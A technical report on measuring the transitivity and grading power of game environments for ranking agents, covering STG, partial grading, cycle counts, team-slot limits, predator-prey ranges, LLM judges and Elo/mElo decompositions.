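The 2014 definition needs an adjustment for team games because it averages over every pair of slots, including pairs in the same team. Teammates always receive the same reward, so the strict inequality can never hold between them. In a game of two against two, four of the twelve ordered pairs of slots are teammates, so with equal slot weights STG can't exceed 2/3, even if the agents fit one order perfectly. Averaging only over pairs of slots in opposing teams removes this limit.

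In 2015, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo revisited the instrumental properties of social tests. They listed validity, reliability, efficiency, boundedness and team symmetry, but omitted grading and discriminating power. Psychologists, however, had been counting cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, since 1940.

### Counting cycles from the number of opponents beaten

*On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) considers a judge who looks at each pair of items in turn and says which is better. If the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the three items form a "circular triad". Many circular triads suggest that the judge is unreliable or that the items have no clear order. For agents in a game, a match result takes the place of the judge's choice.

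Counting the cycles doesn't require going through the triples. If three agents fit an order, exactly one of them beats the other two. If they form a cycle, none does. An agent that beats s opponents is therefore the best agent in C(s, 2) ordered triples, one for every pair of opponents it beats, where C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2. Adding these up counts every ordered triple once, and the remaining triples are cycles:

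$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{s_k}{2}$$

In the example, A, B and C each beat two opponents and D beats none. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) proves the formula by the same argument. Counting losses instead of wins gives the same total, since every ordered triple also has exactly one agent that loses to the other two. A, B and C each lose once and D loses three times, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 3.

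The formula also gives a quick check for cycles when every pair of agents has met and produced a winner. If ten agents fit one order, the best beats nine opponents, the next beats eight, and so on down to zero. So if two agents have beaten the same number of opponents, there must be a cycle.

To turn the count into a score, Kendall and Babington Smith divided it by the largest number of cycles that n agents can form:

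$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} (n^3 - n)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ (n^3 - 4n)/24 & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

This coefficient of consistency, ζ, runs from 0 to 1. Four agents can form at most two cycles, so the single cycle in the example gives ζ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The same cycle gives an STG of 0.75. When weights are equal, there are no ties and the same agent wins from either slot, STG is 1 − T/C(n, 3), so it divides the number of cycles by the number of triples instead of by the largest possible number of cycles.

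The choice of divisor matters because most triples can't be cycles at once. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that the largest possible share of cyclic triples falls towards one quarter as the pool grows. This puts a floor under STG:

| Agents | Triples | Most cycles possible | Lowest possible STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
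| 10 | 120 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 41,650 | 0.74 |

An STG of 0.75 is halfway between worst and best for four agents. For 100 agents it is almost as bad as possible, with a coefficient of consistency (ζ) of 0.03. Comparisons between pools of different sizes should therefore use ζ, or at least give the lowest possible STG next to the actual one. Software from the University of Tübingen prints the number of cycles, the maximum possible number, and the number expected from random choices.

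The number of cycles also depends on how far apart two agents are in the ranking when the lower one beats the higher. Suppose ten agents fit a perfect order except that the last beats the first. Each of the eight agents between them then forms a cycle with those two, which lowers STG to 0.933 even though the ranking is wrong about only one of the 45 pairings. If the third agent had beaten the first instead, there would be only one cycle, and if the second had, there would be none, because the two would trade places in the order.

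### Language models as judges

Pokharel and colleagues applied the coefficient to language models acting as judges. They gave three small open models pairs of households in need of housing, or pairs of emergency patients, and asked which should come first. Each of the three sets of households contained between 325 and 698 households. Comparing every pair would have taken many queries, so they sampled 40% of the pairs.

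The formula based on win totals doesn't work when pairs are missing, but the share of cycles can still be estimated from the triples in which all three pairs were compared. If 40% of pairs are sampled at random, this leaves 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the triples, which for 325 households is still more than 360,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the outcomes, as it does in a tournament that keeps matching winners with winners.

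The results also show that a model's comparisons can be consistent within one run without producing a similar ranking in the next. Llama-3-8B had the highest coefficient of the three models on all four datasets. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure, Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings on all four, although it had the lowest coefficient on three of them. A judge that picked a new random order for each run and answered every question according to it would get a perfect coefficient every time, even though its rankings would be unrelated.

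In principle, STG avoids this problem because it uses expected results, which are fixed, as is any order they contain. In practice, an evaluator has only estimates of those results. An STG calculated from one tournament describes that tournament's results, and a second tournament might give an equally high STG with a different order.

Pokharel and colleagues also tested how the coefficient changes with the size of the pool. In simulations, they spaced the items evenly along a scale and made upsets rarer the further apart two items were. Cycles then occurred almost only among close neighbours, so their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of items, n, while the number of triples grew with n³, and the coefficient rose towards 1. With the language models' real judgements, the share of triples that formed cycles stayed about the same as the sample grew. Enlarging the pool therefore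 raises the coefficient if the added agents are clearly better or worse than the existing ones, but not necessarily otherwise.

### Ties and partial grading

STG handles ties poorly. If three agents all draw with each other, no strict order exists, so the triple scores 0, the same as a cycle. But the draws are consistent with any ranking, unlike a cycle, which contradicts them all.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore define partial grading (PG) the same way as STG, but with "at most" (≤) in place of "less than" (<). Three agents that all tie now pass, because every order satisfies the inequalities. The four-agent example has no ties, so its PG is also 3/4.

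However, a perfect PG may mean very little. If all agents always tie, PG is 1 and STG is 0. This can happen in real games such as matching pennies. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that any program with a source of truly random bits will win half its rounds of that game in the long run. A group of such programs would get a PG of 1, and both kinds of discriminating power would be zero. Reports of PG should always include STG or discriminating power.

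If results don't depend on the slots, a triple that contains a tie always fails STG. It always passes PG, because a tie can count in either direction and at least one direction avoids a cycle. PG therefore fails only on cycles, so 1 − PG is the share of triples that form cycles and PG − STG is the share with at least one tie.

PG is lenient, though. Kułakowski treats a tie as a statement that two items are equally good. On that reading, if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x should tie with z. He therefore counts some triples as inconsistent even though they pass PG:

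| Results among three agents | STG | PG | Kułakowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, one order fits | 1 | 1 | consistent |
| No ties, a cycle | 0 | 0 | inconsistent |
| One tie, and the third agent beats both or loses to both | 0 | 1 | consistent |
| One tie, and the third agent beats one and loses to the other | 0 | 1 | inconsistent |
| Two ties and one win | 0 | 1 | inconsistent |
| Three ties | 0 | 1 | consistent |

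Whether two ties and a win should count as inconsistent depends on what a tie means. If a tie only means that two agents are too close to separate, x may be slightly better than y and y slightly better than z, with only the gap between x and z large enough to produce a win. PG is right not to count this pattern as inconsistent.

A triple with one tie is more worrying when the third agent beats one of the tied agents and loses to the other. If x beats y and y beats z, the gap between x and z should be the largest of the three, but these two tie. Such triples can also combine into a longer cycle. Suppose again that W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, but that W now ties with Y and X ties with Z. Every triple contains a tie, so PG is 1, but the four wins still form a cycle and no order fits them, even with ties allowed. Unlike an STG of 1, a PG of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee an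 order for the whole group.

The coefficient of consistency also fails when there are ties. Kułakowski gives an example with four items in which the second beats the first, the fourth beats the third, and all other pairs tie. Each of the four triples has two ties and one win, so all four are inconsistent by his definition. The old formula divides by two, the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items without ties, so it would give ζ = 1 − 4/2 = −1. He works out a new maximum for comparisons with ties and divides by that instead. Another old remedy is to break ties with a coin toss, but this can create cycles that were not in the results.

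### When the slot decides the match

The calculations so far assume that the slots don't affect who wins. Suppose instead that the agent in slot 2 always wins. With i = 1 and j = 2, the test puts the worse agent of each pair in slot 1, where it loses as required. Every order passes, so every triple scores 1. With i = 2 and j = 1, the test puts the worse agent in slot 2, where it wins, so every triple scores 0. With equal slot weights, STG and PG are both 1/2, even though the agents make no difference to any result.

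A group in which half the triples are ordered and half are cycles would also have an STG of 1/2. Discriminating power, measured by FD, distinguishes the two cases. When the slot alone determines the result, replacing one agent with another never changes it, so FD is zero.

A smaller slot advantage has the same effect on closely matched agents. If the advantage outweighs the skill difference in all three pairings, the agent in the better slot wins every match, and the triple scores 1 for one slot order and 0 for the other. The triple therefore contributes 1/2 whether the three agents would fit an order or form a cycle without the slot advantage.

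A score of 1 for both slot orders is much stronger evidence, because it means that both give the same ranking. Suppose instead that i = 1 and j = 2 put X below Y, while i = 2 and j = 1 put Y below X. With X in slot 1 and Y in slot 2, Y would have to win the match for the first ranking, and X would have to win the same match for the second. So if STG is 1 for both slot orders, the better agent wins from either slot.

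An evaluator can also average each pair's results over the two slots before running the test once, as in the four-agent table. If slot 2 always wins, all the agents then tie, which gives an STG of 0 and a PG of 1 and shows there is nothing to rank. But averaging hides agents that are good in only one role. The evaluator can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting STG for each slot order alongside the averaged version.

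### Monotonicity in matching pennies

The order of these two steps matters in a counterexample that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues constructed for matching pennies. They wanted to know whether pairwise matches could produce a scale of intelligence. This would require monotonicity, their term for transitivity applied to average results over both roles. If b scores better than a, and c scores better than b, then c should score better than a.

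In their version, the game runs for many rounds, the moves are 0 and 1, and the player who wins when the moves agree is the predictor, while the other is the evader. Three simple programs play as follows when they are predictors:

- Constant always plays 1.
- Copier opens with 0, then repeats its opponent's first move forever.
- Contrarian opens with 0, then plays the opposite of its opponent's first move forever.

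(The names are added here for readability.) As evaders, they flip every move that these rules produce. For example, when Constant is the predictor it plays 1, 1, 1 and so on. Copier, as the evader, would play 0, 1, 1, 1 by its own rule, so it flips this to 1, 0, 0, 0 and wins every round from the second onwards. The other matches also settle down after the first round:

| Pairing | Winner when the first-named is predictor | Winner when the first-named is evader | Average result |
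|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and Copier | Copier | Copier | Copier is better |
| Copier and Contrarian | Contrarian | Copier | tie |
| Contrarian and Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant is better |

Copier is better than Constant, and Constant is better than Contrarian. Monotonicity requires Copier to be better than Contrarian too, but those two tie, so it fails. The programs use no randomness, so playing more rounds won't change the result.

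On the averaged results, STG is 0 because of the tie, while PG is 1 because the order Contrarian, Constant, Copier satisfies all three "at most" conditions. Testing each slot order separately and then averaging gives 1/2 for both scores. That same order passes even the strict test when the worse agent is always the predictor, but no order passes when the worse agent is always the evader, because whichever of Copier and Contrarian is the evader wins their match. Anyone reporting either score should therefore say whether they averaged over slots before or after testing the triples.

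Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider sorting agents into levels instead of a full order. In one such scheme, proposed by Bill Hibbard, an agent reaches a level only if it can defeat every opponent up to a certain complexity. Agents on different levels are comparable, and those on the same level count as roughly equal. However, a single loss can greatly lower an agent's level. A copy of an excellent player that deliberately loses to one particular weak opponent would fall to the lowest level, despite being nearly identical to the original. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that average results make a more meaningful scale, though averaging requires someone to decide how much each opponent should count.

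### Narrow wins and crushing ones

STG depends only on which agent in each pair wins more often. Three agents that fit one order score 1 whether the stronger agent in each pair wins 51% or 99% of games. The Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues describe beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 70%, 100% and 60%, and they count as one cyclic triple, as would three agents in a cycle with win rates of 50.1%. An evaluator would want to know about the Go cycle, because the best program to pick depends on the opponent, but the 50.1% cycle hardly matters for any practical choice.

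Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest that if STG and PG are high, a rating derived from the results will be highly consistent with them, and that evaluators could then use it to fill the environment with stronger opponents or teammates. The claim of consistency is too optimistic for ratings based on average results, because averages depend on win margins, which STG doesn't measure. Suppose A wins 51% of its matches against B and 51% against C, while B wins 99% against C. The order is A, B, C, and STG is 1. But the mean win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.25 for C, so B gets the highest rating even though it loses to A more often than it wins.

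A deserves first place if the purpose is to choose an agent for a match between the two, and B does if it is to choose one for a league with many opponents like C. An evaluator who publishes STG should include the win rates, so that readers can see how often each agent beats those ranked below it.

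## Comparing environments by their grading scores

STG and PG describe one group of agents in one environment. Someone choosing an environment for a new benchmark may not know which agents will enter, so they want a score for the environment alone. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo considered calculating each property for a representative sample of agents. To describe the environment itself, they instead calculated the lowest and highest values each property can take across all possible choices of agents.

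### General, Left and Right ranges

Let E be the evaluated agents with their weights, O the populating agents, and P(E, O) the value of a property such as STG. All slots have equal weight, and so do all line-ups. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define three ranges:

$$\text{General: from } \min_{E,O} P(E,O) \text{ to } \max_{E,O} P(E,O)$$

$$\text{Left: from } \min_{E,O} P(E,O) \text{ to } \min_{O}\max_{E} P(E,O)$$

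$$\text{Right: from } \max_{O}\min_{E} P(E,O) \text{ to } \max_{E,O} P(E,O)$$

The upper end of the Left range is the best score possible with the most damaging populating agents. The lower end of the Right range is the score that the most helpful populating agents guarantee, whichever agents the evaluator tests. If these two values are far from the ends of the General range, the choice of populating agents matters a lot.

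An invented example shows how to read the ranges. Suppose an environment has only three possible populations, and we know the lowest and highest STG that any evaluated agents can get with each:

| Populating agents | Lowest STG | Highest STG |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The General range is 0 to 0.9. The Left range is 0 to 0.4, because no group can score above 0.4 with Y. The Right range is 0.3 to 0.9, because Z guarantees at least 0.3.

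However, no single population produces the Right range. Z guarantees 0.3 but never allows more than 0.7, while X allows 0.9 but guarantees nothing. An organiser who took the range to describe the best available test would therefore expect too much. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo warn that the best values of different properties may require different populating agents, so an environment may not reach them all at once. The example shows that this can happen even within one property.

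### Results for five environments

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo compared matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and three larger games. In their version of predator-prey, one prey and three predators start in the corners of a 4×4 grid with some blocked cells. Each agent moves up to one cell per turn, and the predators win if one of them shares a cell with the prey within six turns. The winning side gets an average reward of 1 and the losing side −1. In Pac-Man, one player collects pills in a maze while four ghosts hunt it. RoboCup soccer is a match between two teams of five robots.

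| Environment | Score | General | Left | Right | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | STG and PG | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| Prisoner's dilemma | STG and PG | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| Predator-prey | STG | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | General proved, others approximated |
| Predator-prey | PG | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 | General proved, others approximated |
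| Pac-Man | STG and PG | like predator-prey | like predator-prey | like predator-prey | estimated |
| RoboCup soccer | STG | worse than the two small games | worst of the five | worst of the five | estimated |
| RoboCup soccer | PG | better than the two small games | worse than predator-prey | worse than predator-prey | estimated |

The estimates for Pac-Man and RoboCup are informal, because these games allow too many situations for a formal analysis.

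Only the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric. In predator-prey, even the three predators can't trade places freely, because they start from different cells.

Fine discriminating power can range from 0 to 1 in matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and predator-prey. A bad population can keep it at 0 in all three, although this is only a conjecture for the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, a population of random players keeps it at 0 because every agent averages 0 against a random opponent. No population guarantees that two different agents will get different results.

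Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also calculate reward dependency, which under their choice of measure is how often an agent's expected result changes when the other agents in the line-up change. Well-chosen populating agents can raise it to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and, by an approximation, to at least 13/28 in predator-prey. A high value is good for a test of social intelligence, where results should depend on the other agents, but it is a concern for a ranking because agents' average results then depend on the opponents the organiser picked.

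### Why teammates fix half the score in predator-prey

The unusual ranges for predator-prey come from the size of its teams. STG and PG average over ordered pairs of slots, and four slots make 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs. With the prey in slot 1, they divide as follows:

| Slot pairs | Number | Effect on STG | Effect on PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey and predator: (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1) | 6 | depends on the agents | depends on the agents |
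| Two predators: (2,3), (2,4), (3,2), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) | 6 | always 0 | always 1 |

Two predators always receive the same reward, so their tie always fails the strict test and passes the lenient one. Half of STG is therefore lost and half of PG is guaranteed, whatever the agents do.

The same calculation works for any environment. If there are N slots and team t has $n_t$ of them, the share of ordered pairs that join teammates is

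$$s = \frac{\sum_t n_t(n_t-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

STG can't exceed 1 − s, and PG can't fall below s. This table applies the formula to the five environments and to Game Arena's Werewolf:

| Environment | Team sizes | Ordered pairs | Teammate pairs | STG at most | PG at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, prisoner's dilemma | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predator-prey | 1 and 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
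| Pac-Man | 1 and 4 | 20 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| RoboCup soccer | 5 and 5 | 90 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Werewolf | 2 and 6 | 56 | 32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Pac-Man's grading therefore can't match predator-prey's, contrary to the informal estimate, because its extra ghost lowers the STG limit to 0.4. STG also compares rewards across slots, which is a problem in Pac-Man. A higher reward in Pac-Man's slot doesn't mean that Pac-Man played better than the ghosts, because Pac-Man's points have no upper limit and the ghosts don't lose what Pac-Man gains.

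Shared rewards limit STG less in RoboCup than in predator-prey, so they can't explain why RoboCup's estimate is the lowest. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo base that estimate on human soccer leagues, where two teams may keep drawing with each other while a third beats one and loses to the other. Their observation about these leagues is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that robot teams would produce the same pattern.

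Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight language models playing Werewolf. Under the 2014 definition, the models' STG still couldn't be above 0.43. A reader unaware of this limit might take such a score to mean that the models were hard to rank.

The limit also depends on the slot weights. Suppose the prey's slot counts for one half and each predator's for one sixth, so that both sides have equal weight. The weighted share of teammate pairs in predator-prey then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the highest possible STG rises to 3/4, although neither the game nor the agents have changed.

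### Does predator-prey grade agents well?

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recognise that shared rewards raise PG and lower STG, but they still call predator-prey "good for grading the evaluated agents". When they compare the Right ranges for PG, they judge predator-prey and Pac-Man clearly the best of the five environments for ordering agents.

The guaranteed half of PG doesn't support this verdict, because it would be there for any agents. To see what the agents contribute, we can average over the six prey-and-predator pairs alone. This doubles STG, and it turns PG into 2 × PG − 1:

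| Range | STG, all pairs | STG, opponents only | PG, all pairs | PG, opponents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Left | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Right | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |

Predator-prey has the same General ranges as matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma. A PG of 1/2 in predator-prey is as bad as a PG of 0 in those games. The proof that PG can fall to 1/2 uses three programs that follow fixed routes across the grid and beat one another in a cycle, in all six pairings of prey and predator.

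A high PG is not enough to make an environment good at grading, because a designer can raise PG just by adding predators. With nine predators and one prey, 72 of the 90 ordered pairs are teammates, so PG is at least 0.8 no matter which agents are used.

In the usual version of predator-prey, researchers test agents only as predators, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that this would change the property values. It would make the grading scores useless, because all the tested slots would belong to one team, so any agents would get an STG of 0 and a PG of 1. An evaluator who only wants to rank predators should compare their average results in the same slots, with the same teammates and prey.

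### What the Left and Right values show

The argument behind the 1/4 in the table of results doesn't establish that well-chosen populating agents can raise predator-prey's lowest STG from 0 to that value, although the table suggests they can. The argument uses three evaluated agents that all play the same way, trying to get caught when they are prey and to catch the prey when they are predators. The predators then win every match, whatever the two populating agents do. As in any game where the slot alone decides the result, (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4) each score 1, while (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) each score 0. The six teammate pairs also score 0.

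The total is 3/12, so this group has an STG of 1/4 with every population. No population can therefore guarantee more than 1/4 or keep every group below 1/4. But this doesn't show that some population guarantees 1/4, or that some population keeps every group from scoring higher than 1/4. The true lower end of the Right range could be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, and the true upper end of the Left range anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo label these values as approximations, but they discuss them as ranges that an organiser can obtain.

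The same three agents have a PG of 3/4, because the teammate pairs now add six to the total. So this group alone can't show that any population guarantees a PG of 3/4 either.

A population that guaranteed an STG of 1/4 might still be a bad choice. Suppose it included two predators so good that they always caught the prey without help. The slot would then decide every match, and every group of evaluated agents would have an STG of exactly 1/4 and a PG of exactly 3/4. By the definitions, this population would be both the most helpful choice and the most damaging one. It would also make ranking impossible, since no evaluated agent could change any result.

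Predator-prey may also fail to distinguish between strong agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo argue that well-coordinated predators leave the prey no chance, so above a certain level of ability the results stop changing. For this reason they don't consider predator-prey a valid test of higher levels of social intelligence. A group of such agents would still have a PG of 3/4, which looks respectable, but much of that score comes from teammates.

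### What a range of 0 to 1 tells a designer

A General range of 0 to 1 for STG means that some group of agents fits one order perfectly, while another has no triple that fits an order. This tells a designer very little about a particular game, because almost any two-player game has this range if we are free to write strange programs as agents. In chess, for example, we could write programs that recognise one another by their opening moves and resign to opponents on a fixed list. STG is 1 if the lists follow a ranking, and 0 if three programs resign to one another in a circle.

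Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are two-slot games, so they have no room for populating agents. Their Left and Right ranges therefore equal the General range by definition, as they would for chess or two-player poker. The fact that no choice of populating agents narrows these ranges is therefore also uninformative.

Predator-prey has slots for populating agents, but the choice of evaluated agents can still matter more. The populating agents stand still both in the proof that STG can reach 1/2 and in the proof that PG can fall to 1/2, yet one group of three evaluated programs fits a perfect order and another forms a complete cycle. An organiser who has chosen the population may therefore still know almost nothing about how well the environment will grade the evaluated agents.

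The agents at the extremes are often very unlike the entrants to a real tournament. One proof obtains a PG of 1 with three evaluated agents that never move. Each of the two populating agents fails to catch the prey with probability 1/√2, so the prey escapes half the time and both sides average 0. The PG is 1 because all the agents tie. Trained agents that play to win might never come close to this case, or to one where every triple forms a cycle. A range doesn't show how common such groups are, so two environments with the same range could have very different scores for the agents someone wants to rank.

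Ranges are more useful for ruling an environment out. If the highest possible STG is low after removing teammate pairs, no group of agents will fit a clear strict order there. For instance, in a game of pure chance with equal odds, all agents tie in expectation, so STG is 0 for every group. A high upper end means only that the environment meets this minimum requirement.

A sample of agents is more informative than a range for choosing between environments that pass. The designer can take agents similar to the expected entrants, such as earlier versions of the same models, and calculate their STG and discriminating power in each environment. If slots are left over, the designer should repeat the calculation with several populations and keep the results separate, as in the invented table of X, Y and Z. The result will only be an estimate for agents of that kind, but those are the agents the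 designer cares about.

### Later uses

The grading ranges don't seem to have spread beyond the people who proposed them. A brief literature search turned up no work by other researchers that applies STG, PG or the three ranges to another environment, though a more thorough search might find some. *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, continued the wider project.

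The amount of work may be one reason. Predator-prey has only four agents, 16 cells and six turns, yet the proofs go through the 12 slot pairs one by one for each bound, and some of the bounds are still approximate. STG for a particular group is much easier to calculate. In a two-player game, it requires only the agents' results against each other from each slot, which many tournaments already record.

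## Measuring how much of the results one number per agent can explain

Counting triples ignores win margins, but Balduzzi and colleagues account for them. They convert win rates to a scale on which Elo's predictions are differences between ratings, then measure what those differences leave unexplained.

### From win rates to log-odds

An agent that wins 80% of its matches against an opponent wins four for every one it loses, so its odds are 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

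$$a_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of matches that agent i wins against agent j. A win rate of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 60% gives 0.41, 80% gives 1.39 and 99% gives 4.60. On this scale the Elo formula becomes a subtraction, $a_{ij} = r_i - r_j$, with one unit of r worth about 174 ordinary Elo points.

If A beats B in 70% of matches, B beats A in 30%. Their odds are 7/3 and 3/7, and the logarithms of these differ only in sign. Every entry in the table of log-odds is therefore the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, which mathematicians call antisymmetry. These are the log-odds for the four agents from the start of the report:

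| | A | B | C | D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.41 | −0.85 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| D | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.04 |

### Splitting the table in two

Any complete table of this kind is the sum of two parts:

$$a_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is the mean of row $i$, counting the zero on the diagonal, and $c_{ij}$ is the remainder. The row means give the part of the results that one number per agent can explain. The $c_{ij}$ terms add up to zero along every row, so anything an agent gains from them against some opponents it loses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues call the two parts the transitive and cyclic components.

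| Pairing | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic remainder | True win rate | Predicted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 70% | 52.8% |
| B against C | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 70% | 52.8% |
| A against C | −0.41 | 0.22 | −0.63 | 40% | 55.5% |
| A against D | 1.39 | 1.50 | −0.11 | 80% | 81.7% |
| B against D | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80.0% |
| C against D | 1.39 | 1.28 | 0.11 | 80% | 78.2% |

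The ratings predict D's results well but the top three agents' results badly. They favour A over C, although C wins 60% of the matches between them.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole table. Over the six pairings, the squared log-odds total 7.37 and the squared remainders total 1.50, so the cyclic share is about 20%.

The method comes from combinatorial Hodge theory, which treats the log-odds as flows along the lines of a network. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to ranking to deal with voters' scores, where many comparisons are missing. Missing comparisons add a third component, called harmonic. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, and no other pairs have met. No three of these agents have all played each other, so checking triples can't detect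 the cycle, but the harmonic component captures it. This component is zero once every pair has met. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds a statistical model of win probabilities on the same split.

Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the cyclic part is zero everywhere. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to additivity, the condition that $a_{ij} + a_{jk} + a_{ki} = 0$ for any agents i, j and k. Under additivity, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A has to beat C 69% of the time.

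### Reading the cyclic share

The cyclic share depends heavily on which agents are in the pool. If D lost 99% of its matches instead of 80%, the share would fall from 20% to about 2%, even if A, B and C's results against one another didn't change. Without D, the share would be 92%. As with STG, someone who cares about first place should calculate the share for the leading agents alone.

The interpretation of the cyclic share also depends on the number of agents. If every log-odds value were an independent random draw and no agent were better than any other, the cyclic share would average 1 − 2/n for n agents, which is 50% for four agents and 80% for ten. The average is lower for four agents because n ratings can fit much of a small table whatever it contains. A cyclic share of 40% is therefore poor evidence of a common order among four agents but fairly good evidence among ten.

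In *The Network HHD*, Strang and colleagues (2020) studied agents whose randomly drawn traits determine their chances against each opponent. They showed that the size of the cyclic part depends on the correlation between A's performance against B and A's performance against C. When agents that do well against one opponent usually do well against another, most of the table is transitive. The cyclic part grows when success depends on the match-up.

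### Extra numbers for the cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo to predict the cyclic part. Their multidimensional Elo, or mElo, gives each agent a rating r and one or more pairs of extra numbers. With one pair, (x, y), the prediction is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\right)$$

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. To see what the new term does, plot each agent as a point with coordinates (x, y). The term is positive when the shorter turn about the origin from i to j runs anticlockwise, and it is larger when the points are far from the origin. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle each have an advantage over the next one, as in rock-paper-scissors. If all the points sit at the origin, the formula is ordinary Elo again.

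The test used eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo and the eighth Zen. Three of the eight formed the cycle described at the start of the report:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, while mElo predicts the right one in all three. Over the whole table, the square root of the summed squared errors is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo, which corresponds to typical errors of about 11 and 5 percentage points.

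Some of this improvement was inevitable because mElo uses more numbers. It describes the 28 pairings among eight programs with 24 numbers, while Elo uses eight. For the four invented agents, a rating and one pair of numbers per agent can reproduce all six win rates exactly, but that doesn't show how well mElo would predict a match between agents that have never met. An evaluator would have to hide some results and test whether mElo predicts them.

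mElo also doesn't settle who should come first. The ratings r still give an order, but the extra numbers can overturn that order in any pairing.

### A perfect order that is not additive

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is perfect and STG is 1. All three log-odds are 0.41, but additivity requires the log-odds for A against C to equal the sum of the other two. The best ratings for A, B and C are 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which predict that A beats B and B beats C 57% of the time, and that A beats C 63% of the time. Each predicted log-odds is off by a third of the actual value, so one ninth of the total squared log-odds counts as cyclic, although there is no cycle. The share would be the same if all three win rates were 90%.

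So some of the cyclic component may come from real cycles, and some from wins that are larger or smaller than additivity allows. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) object to treating both as departures from transitivity.

Non-additive results can also make Elo rank agents in the wrong order, as mean win rates did in the earlier example of 51%, 51% and 99%. That example belongs to a family that Bertrand and colleagues use, in which A beats both B and C with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. When every pair plays the same number of matches, fitted Elo ratings rank agents by the sum of their win rates against each opponent. A's sum is 2γ and B's is (1 − γ) + δ, so B ranks first when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. For example, if A beats each opponent 60% of the time, B ranks first when it beats C more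 than 80% of the time.

Averaging log-odds instead doesn't cure this. With γ at 60%, B's row mean overtakes A's when δ passes 77%, even sooner than with Elo.

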